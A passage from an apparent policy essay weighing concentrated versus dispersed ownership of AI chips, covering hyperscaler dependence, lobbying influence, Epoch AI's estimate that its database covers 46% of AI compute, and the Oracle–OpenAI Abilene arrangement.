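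If everyone rents chips, the companies that own them also gain power. Many AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already depend almost entirely on the hyperscalers for computing power, according to Epoch AI. Some hyperscalers develop competing models, and any of them could raise prices or turn a customer away.

Barnett acknowledges that the political influence of AI companies could prevent governments from restraining AI. He considers that influence reversible but thinks dispersed chips would be difficult to track down again. The influence may be harder to reverse than he thinks. A few companies that controlled most of the world's computing power could be easy to inspect but hard to regulate, because they could lobby against the rules and governments would depend on their services.

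Even when a few companies own most AI chips, outsiders may not know about many of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its public database of large data centres covers 46% of the AI computing power in operation, with a range of 30% to 79%. A government could learn much more by questioning five companies, but it would need the legal power to make them answer.

Concentration also makes each exit larger. Epoch AI reports that Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and OpenAI uses them. If OpenAI could no longer pay, Oracle would have to find new customers for about 250 times the computing power of the eBay lot.
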